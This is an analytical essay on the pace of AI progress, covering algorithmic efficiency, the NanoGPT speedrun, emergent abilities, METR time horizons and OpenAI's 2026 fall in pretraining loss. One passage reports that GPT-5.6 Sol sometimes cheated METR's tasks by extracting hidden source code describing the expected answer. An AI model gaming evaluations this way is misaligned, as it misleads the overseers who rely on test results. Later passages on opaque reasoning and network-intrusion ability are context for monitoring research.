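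In total, they account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the whole decade of progress might have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they allow for cheaper hardware.

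Scale dependence can therefore make it look as if researchers are still inventing better methods when they are only building larger models. The paper describes a hypothetical series of sparse transformers that share one design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

The exact totals are uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is an extrapolation of more than four orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

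The list of tested changes is also short. A critic's reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, names many features of DeepSeek's and Kimi's models that the experiments left out, such as new forms of attention and training a model to predict several tokens at once. For sparse networks, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, based on earlier research. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. The paper may therefore have missed some recent inventions, but the gain from sparse networks makes scale look more important.

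### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows the size of individual improvements in more detail. People compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) studied all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so each record increased speed by about 4.6% on average.

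METR, with help from Claude, also sorted the records by how original the idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as updating a software library or changing a setting, account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold total, which leaves about 1.5-fold for deeper ideas. By origin, techniques imported directly from papers or libraries gave 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and new inventions gave 1.6-fold (these factors multiply to roughly the total).

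A 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to more than sixfold a year, but most of the early records came from applying existing research to an old design. Gundlach treats the contest as repeating the progress made since GPT-2 in 2019 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. This estimate leaves out gains from better data because the contest keeps the training text fixed.

The record includes only successes, so nobody knows how many ideas failed for each one that worked. Some of the tricks also work only on small models. But the contest has produced ideas that are useful elsewhere. Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters, first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. One third of the records since January 2025 contain inventions, compared with one of the first 20 records.

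### How small gains add up

Twenty improvements of 10% each multiply efficiency by 1.1<sup>20</sup>, or 6.7. If they arrive evenly over a year, progress is smooth. A single 6.7-fold improvement late in the year leads to the same place by a very different path:

| End of quarter | Five gains of 10% per quarter | One 6.7-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
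| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Losing one of the twenty small gains would matter little, since the other nineteen would still give a 6.1-fold improvement, whereas the other path depends entirely on one discovery. Users may notice less difference between the two paths, because a company can release a year of small improvements at once in a new model.

Twenty gains of 10% multiply to 6.7-fold only if each is measured on top of all the earlier ones, as in the speedrun. Someone who tests twenty ideas separately and multiplies the results will probably overestimate the total. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with modern transformers, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. If the twenty gains overlapped by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, they would combine to only about 3.6-fold.

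Even a sudden 6.7-fold gain in efficiency might be too small to count as a jump, which requires a year's worth of progress at once. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year from all causes together. Multiplying efficiency by 6.7 adds 0.168 × ln 6.7, or 0.32 units, which is about seven months of progress. A full year's worth would take a 26-fold gain. At the slower pace they found for the period before April 2024, about 0.35 units a year, an eightfold gain would be enough.

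None of the small changes in Gundlach and colleagues' table comes close to either figure. The transformer exceeds both at large scale, but its sevenfold gain at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have fallen short. A scale-dependent improvement can thus bring a modest gain at first and then speed up progress for as long as training runs keep growing.

This conversion works only for changes that save training compute, so it doesn't fully capture reasoning training, which also lets a model use more computation when it answers. Ho's essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with roughly ten times as much compute. A change like reasoning training is a better candidate for causing a sudden rise in capability than another change to the activation function.

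### Room for more, and the cost of finding it

Slocum was probably right that much remains untried. The speedrun was still producing new inventions after almost two years on one small model. One of its later records came partly from an AI system called Station, which found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Gundlach thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, especially if researchers make larger changes to the network. People also learn from far less text than language models do, so much more efficient learning must be possible, though perhaps not through small changes.

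But having many untried ideas does not guarantee quick progress. The typical gain is a few per cent, and gains overlap. Tests on small models can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others may look useless on a small model and become valuable on a large one. The unreliability of small-scale results could explain why developers ignored so many of the published improvements that eggsyntax mentioned.

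Measuring how much small changes to the training method help takes a lot of compute. A trial at a hundredth of the scale of Nesov's estimated 2026 run would take 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about two-thirds of what GPT-4's training run used. Patel and Han trained their largest models with about 130 million times less compute than that 2026 run. Outsiders can try thousands of variations at Patel and Han's scale, but only a few companies can test many of them anywhere near the frontier.

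More compute makes the best ideas both more valuable and easier to recognise. Forethought points out that if the transformer were invented only now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. This fits Slocum's pairing of modest algorithmic changes with more compute, because each makes the other more valuable.

If much of the gain from algorithms comes from running existing ideas at larger scale, that gain will shrink when compute growth slows. AI systems that do research on a fixed stock of chips would face the same limit. Aschenbrenner's count added the gains from compute and algorithms together as if one could continue without the other.

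## Have capabilities jumped, sped up or climbed steadily?

The inputs to AI progress, mainly training compute and many small improvements in method, have grown fairly smoothly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR finds that the average percentage gain per record has stayed about the same since January 2025. Results can still look sudden on tasks with many steps, for the reason Douglas and Bricken gave, and the effect is stronger on longer tasks.

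Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the task 0.97<sup>100</sup> of the time, or about 5%. At 99% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time. How sudden this looks depends on the length of the task:

| Reliability per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task | Length finished half the time |
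|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | almost never | 23 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Someone with 100-step tasks sees a useless tool become a dependable one, but that is poor evidence that the model itself changed suddenly.

The last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the error rate falls by the same percentage every year, the length keeps doubling at a steady pace, as METR's time horizons have for long stretches. This is only a rough picture of how real models work, because they catch some of their own mistakes and some steps are much harder than others.

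### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about a version of this problem in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then improved sharply. If abilities could appear without warning, the next model might have almost any new skill.

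Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused much of the suddenness. When only an exact answer counts, a model gets no credit for four correct digits out of five. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets all five right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When they gave partial credit on GPT-3's arithmetic, the sharp rise became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

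Later work supported part of each argument. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tests stays at chance until pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scoring, so the scoring doesn't explain every threshold. But the loss itself falls smoothly, and models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well.

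Overall ability can climb steadily even if success on each task comes suddenly. If 1,000 tasks each switch from failure to success at a random moment over ten years, about two will switch in a typical week. A jump in general ability requires many tasks to switch at about the same time, so it should show up in measures that cover many tasks.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four such measures: its Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to only the early results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.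 Because the test scores predictions of later results, a flexible curve gains no advantage from being able to fit almost any past data.

A straight line fit the first three measures poorly. The best fit across them was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, with the reasoning line higher and steeper. But on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well, so we cannot tell from the data whether progress changed abruptly in late 2024 or accelerated gradually. The cause is also uncertain, because within a few months companies began to use more RL, train models to write out their reasoning, and use more computation for each answer.

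On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the results best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent RL has not concentrated on. A break would also be hard to detect, because only about a year of results predate reasoning models. Progress was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks.

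In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the result for its own index and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. So reasoning training clearly sped up progress but did not quite produce a jump.

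Judging by the scores behind the older rate, reasoning training is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. The best score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by 11 points in the 12 months to GPT-4.5. Progress had therefore sped up before reasoning models existed, and it continued in models that did not use reasoning. However, GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points, and later models without reasoning may have benefited from some of the same RL.

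This index showed no further acceleration by the summer of 2026. In mid-August the highest score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, while the trend line had reached 164.5. That shortfall is too small to show a slowdown, since 162.5 is within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next leading model (161.2 to 169.9).

### How fast time horizons are growing

METR's first estimate, a doubling about every seven months, covered models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which gave shorter doubling times for recent years:

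| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 95% range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. The 3.5-month figure in *METR Time Horizons* falls between the results of two fits to METR's data, which were three months for 2025 models alone and four months for 2024 and 2025 models together.

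Part of the change in the table came from the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although none of the models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Difficulty also does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models progressed through most of this easier range between GPT-4o (May 2024, about 6 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 60 minutes). The acceleration appeared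 in the same period, so some of it was probably an artefact of the scale.

Some of the acceleration remains after that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. METR also treats its estimates of how long tasks take people as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those estimates, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves, however, could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

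Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no very large jumps at the time. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours. By Greenblatt's calculation, horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer run.

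The test has since become too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range of 5 to 40. These ranges are wide enough to allow several doublings, so the similar estimates don't show that the horizon had stopped growing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

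Cheating added to the uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke the rules, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such runs as failures. If it counted them as successes, the estimate would rise from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

Reliable performance has improved less dramatically. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the horizon at 80% success barely moved after GPT-4, rose rapidly as RL grew, and returned to roughly its earlier slope after o3. That pattern fits a jump, although it is based on only a handful of models. *METR Time Horizons* also expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute. It estimated that two years of 3.5-month doublings would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, putting them about two years ahead of it.

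In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

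Time horizons for real work inside the companies look far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from capability scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. Shorter horizons are unsurprising because company projects are messier than METR's tasks. The slower growth matters more here because it suggests that part of the acceleration has not carried over to ordinary research work.

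### Two companies, two different dates

A trend line through the best models across all companies can hide changes in the pace of progress at each company. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that the pace doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic, at different times. If reasoning training caused both speedups, each should have started when the company began releasing reasoning models.

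Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check:

| Company and models | Change in score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI: o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 126.5 to 144.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 144.4 to 162.5 | 21 |

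These scores support the difference in timing, though neither change is an exact doubling. OpenAI's scores began rising much more than twice as fast when its reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's sped up in the second half of 2025, although its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out that February. That model scored 7.5 points more than the best Claude of four months earlier, but over the next five months Anthropic's best score rose by only about 6 points a year. Each score is uncertain by a couple of points, so rates over such short periods are rough, but reasoning training seems to have produced a jump at Anthropic, and the acceleration came later.

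Anthropic may have taken longer to expand its RL. If so, its later speed-up was the same change OpenAI had already gone through, and there is no particular reason to expect another. Or the speed-up may have had a new cause, such as larger models or AI that helps with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) favours a large role for AI research assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports the assessment's estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 as roughly twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, but they count against treating reasoning training as a single event that made the whole industry faster from late 2024.

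A second speed-up at OpenAI would be more informative, since reasoning training could not easily explain it. The company's pretraining loss began to fall sharply in early 2026, which might be the start of one.

### How big would a real jump be?

In a 2025 LessWrong debate about sudden takeoffs, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described a large jump as a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold and methods improved fourfold each year, effective compute would grow 20-fold in one year and 400-fold in two.

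Greenblatt thought such a jump was about 10% likely before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% likely at any point before vastly superhuman AI. He gave a 3% chance to a much more extreme scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI.

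Two years of progress means different amounts on different measures, and much more at the recent pace than at the older one:

| Measure | Two years at the older pace | Two years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 12 points | 28 points |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 13 times longer | 48 to 295 times longer |

The older pace for time horizons is a doubling every 196 days. The recent range uses 131 days and 89 days.

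The arrival of reasoning models came closest to this standard on a broad measure. Between June and December 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130.0 to 142.7, about two years of progress at the older pace. The rise came in two steps of roughly a year each, first with o1-mini and then with o1. At the older pace, about three of the 12.7 points would have come in those six months anyway, which leaves an extra gain of about 1.6 years. At the faster recent pace, the whole rise would take only 11 months. No new record since then has beaten the previous one by more than 3.2 points, or about three months of progress at the recent pace.

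This comparison of individual models supports the idea of a jump more than Epoch AI's fitted lines do, which were only nine months apart at the start. The comparison starts just before a burst of releases, while the lines average over slow and fast periods. On either calculation, the gain from reasoning training was less than two years of progress.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and was dramatically better at hacking. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Seven months is a lot for one model, but it is less than a third of Greenblatt's two years and applies to a single skill.

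The gain was smaller on broader measures. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index, which would put it four months ahead of the trend. When outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos was close to the existing trend. Todd's best guess at the reason for the difference is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

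Todd considers four explanations. Mythos could be a fluke, or a case of Anthropic catching up. Anthropic might have raised training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the company's earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. Models might also be learning general skills for long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the fluke and the larger training run most plausible. If a larger run was the cause, Anthropic made this progress earlier than it otherwise would have, and it could not keep enlarging its models at that rate.

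Models released after Mythos make it less likely that the apparent change was a pure fluke. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index and found that it fits a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper than before. But dprkay had expected this pattern, and a chart with so few models can fit several explanations. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone.

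### GPT-6 Astra

The most abrupt result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than five months before the report, had never succeeded. The network was well secured and had no deliberate weaknesses, but nobody was actively defending it, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

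A model can go from never succeeding at a network attack to always succeeding without an enormous jump in ability, because an attack is a long chain of steps. Suppose it takes 100 steps and each model makes ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts about one time in 20, and a model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten equally often. Raising the success rate from 26% to 74% only requires cutting the error rate per step from 1.3% to 0.3%. That is a little over two halvings, or six to nine months of progress at METR's recent doubling times.

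That is the smallest gain that would fit these invented numbers, and the true gain could be much larger. A test that models either always or never pass is a poor measure of the size of a gain, because a model that barely succeeds gets the same result as one that succeeds easily. Partial scores, such as how far into the network each model got, would help, as would a series of increasingly difficult networks. Mythos became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network only in April, so cyber ability clearly rose fast in 2026.

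Astra may have made a larger leap in opaque reasoning, which a model does without writing it out. Greenblatt calls the jump massive and thinks Astra can solve hard competition mathematics problems this way. Earlier progress was slow. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to compare models that had to answer without a chain of thought. Their time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5.

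Two years of progress at that pace would lengthen the horizon from 3 to 12 minutes. Hard competition problems often take people longer than 12 minutes, so Astra could well have made a two-year jump in this skill within months of GPT-5.5. Part of Astra is a looped transformer, the sort of modest design change Slocum had in mind. OpenAI also changed other things. The effect on general ability is harder to see because earlier models could already solve such problems by writing out their steps.

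## What caused the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026?

AI companies rarely reveal how well their models predict text before reinforcement learning, because rivals could use the figures to judge how their training is going. In November 2026 OpenAI published them for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of internal code. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures across the industry mattered more than the help the figures would give competitors. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for nearly three years and then improved very fast. This is the closest real case to what Slocum described, since OpenAI may have fixed a fault in its training and then resumed scaling.

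Several values in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct next token, which is *e* to the power of minus the loss.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | 40% |
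| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 (2024–2025) | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (2026) | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still little better than GPT-4. The gains resumed with GPT-5.3 and had become very large by GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased internal model did even better.

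### How sharp the bend is

Cotra and Denain left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The second is 7.1 times steeper than the first (0.156 a year against 0.022). The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

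The first line describes the years before 2026 poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved except for GPT-4.5. The rate of 0.022 a year averages these two periods. OpenAI had therefore made quick progress in pretraining before, and the ratio of seven is so high largely because it compares 2026 with a mostly flat period.

Even so, the bend needs explaining, because scaling laws lead one to expect the opposite. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, if training compute grows fivefold a year, each year removes about a quarter of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Each year's fall is then a quarter smaller than the last. For the fall to become several times faster, compute must have grown unusually quickly, the method must have improved, or the measurement must be misleading. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

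| Explanation | What one would expect in 2026 | What one would expect in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired a stalled programme and caught up | A sharp bend only at companies that had stalled | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| Better network design or data | Lower loss than before at the same training compute | Further gains only if further ideas arrive |
| AI help with research | Similar bends at all companies with similar AI | The fall continues or gets faster |
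| A fault in the measurement | A much smaller bend on other kinds of text | No particular pattern |

More than one of them could be true. AI could have helped to find the fault in a stalled programme, for example.

### Two years of research arriving at once

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues that publicly known events explain most of the fall. gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, close to METR's February break, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps in several overlapping steps, using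 computing power it already had.

As a rough example of such a backlog, suppose training compute could have grown fivefold a year and methods improved threefold a year, but a company used neither in its pretrained models for two years. When it then used both, its effective compute would rise by a factor of 5<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup>, or 225. By the Chinchilla formula, that would remove about 62% of the remaining gap to the lowest possible loss, compared with 38% for one year of such growth. The fall would look sharp after two flat years, even though research had not sped up.

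OpenAI may also have learned more about pretraining during the years when its loss stayed flat. A company can use a better method to train a cheaper model that predicts equally well, which is useful when hundreds of millions of people use the product. Later it can use the same method to train a model that predicts better.

GPT-4.5 is partial evidence against the view that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. OpenAI enlarged its pretrained model for that release and the loss fell, but its next models went back to about GPT-4's level. GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, more than a year after GPT-4.5 and about a month after Spud. According to Mowshowitz, its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. Most of the fall to 0.76 came after that. This timing is consistent with gw's account, in which the repair came first and the larger runs followed, but something new in the second half of the year could also have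 contributed substantially.

gw does not claim to have proved the catch-up explanation, only that it should be the default until someone finds evidence against it, and faults METR for leaving it out of its analysis. That seems right as a starting point. It needs no new force, and it accounts for both the flat years and the timing of the break. Its weakest support is Brockman's remark, since company leaders have good reason to make a new model sound like the product of years of work.

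If gw is right, the case supports part of Slocum's prediction, because large improvements followed within months once OpenAI found the fix. But finding it took OpenAI about two years, even with ample funding, and outsiders could not have predicted the timing from the flat losses. The fault also lay in how one company trained its models, and fixing it let that company use known methods at larger scale. Slocum's claim is broader, that small changes could remove the main weaknesses of language models in general.

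### New methods, or AI doing the research

OpenAI's looped layers are the best-known new method that could explain the fall. They let the model do more computation per prediction without adding parameters, which could lower the loss. They may account for part of the fall between GPT-5.5 and the Astra models, and a larger model or better data could account for the rest.

Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would help to separate these causes. If the 2026 models lie on the curve that earlier models followed, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie well below it, a better design or better data made each operation more effective. The plot would not show who found the improvements. That would require knowing when OpenAI's researchers had each main idea and how much AI contributed to it. Ideas from 2024 that were not used in a large run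 until two years later would favour gw's explanation, while a cluster of ideas from 2026 would fit AI assistance better.

### Could the measurement be at fault?

Mowshowitz warns that the published figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) before GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 900. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 980 longer tokens, the same total error gives a loss of 0.918, and the model looks worse although it predicts the file equally well.

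An error of this kind could have hidden real progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again without correcting for it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would show whether tokenizer changes distorted the comparison.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. This makes tiny differences unreliable, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but all the models were tested on the same code, and a fall of more than 0.1 is too large to dismiss as noise. A more serious worry is that a newer model may have trained on near-copies of the test code. OpenAI kept the test files out of training, but programmers reuse code.

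The philosopher Toby Ord objected more broadly that the shape of the curve may come from the choice of text. Companies now emphasize code more in training, so a newer model may have a lower loss on code without being much better at predicting anything else.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters. He took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose weights anyone can download. He measured how well their pretrained versions predicted web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all published after the models' training data ended. He corrected for differences between tokenizers. The results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main finding was the same whichever he used.

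This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole bend, but it does not rule out a large effect at OpenAI. The correlation across models from many companies could be strong even if one company raised the share of code in one year. Results on individual datasets in Ivanov's study also agreed less well than the three broad averages. OpenAI could answer the objection directly by publishing the loss of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on recent web pages or scientific papers.

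### Anthropic's curve bends less

On 4 December Anthropic published its own losses in reply. According to Techkoll, METR judged that these also seemed to fall faster in 2026 than before, but that the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so we can't tell from the two curves whose models predict text better, or compare the slopes exactly.

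The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic favours the catch-up explanation. Anthropic also had capable AI to help with its research in 2026, and METR judged that this help played a large role in the company's recent progress. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's bend, we would expect a similarly sharp bend at Anthropic. Anthropic's curve bends less, which fits a company that had not stalled and so had no backlog to use up. The slight bend that METR does see could reflect a cause common to both companies, such as larger data centres or AI assistance, but its effect would be smaller than OpenAI's figures alone suggest.

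It also means that the field as a whole did not necessarily advance as sharply as OpenAI did. When a company catches up with its rivals, its own loss can fall sharply while the best available AI improves at the usual pace.

### Why capability scores did not bend

In a note of 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich found no upward break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index to match the fall in loss, Techkoll reports. If models had suddenly become much better at prediction, their scores on tests of ability might be expected to turn upwards too.

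A crude calculation shows how large the mismatch could be. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss about 0.027 lower. If every reduction of that size were worth ten points, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would be worth about 50 points, or about three years of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov gives as Epoch AI's trend for leading models. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported in September, it would be about three and a half years. Two models are a weak basis for converting loss into index points, and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. But it is hard to believe that the whole fall in loss was worth that much and did not show up on either index.

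Kinniment and her colleagues suggest that ability depends on how well the pretrained model predicts and how well the finished model uses a long answer to work through a problem. The indices let models write at length, so both raise a model's score. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models became much better at using long answers while their pretraining loss barely changed. In 2026, better prediction may have supplied more of the gain and longer reasoning less, so overall scores kept rising at about the same rate. The researchers present this as a possible explanation in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

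Ivanov's study supports the idea that both parts matter. Among open models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index, by 6.9 points per year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

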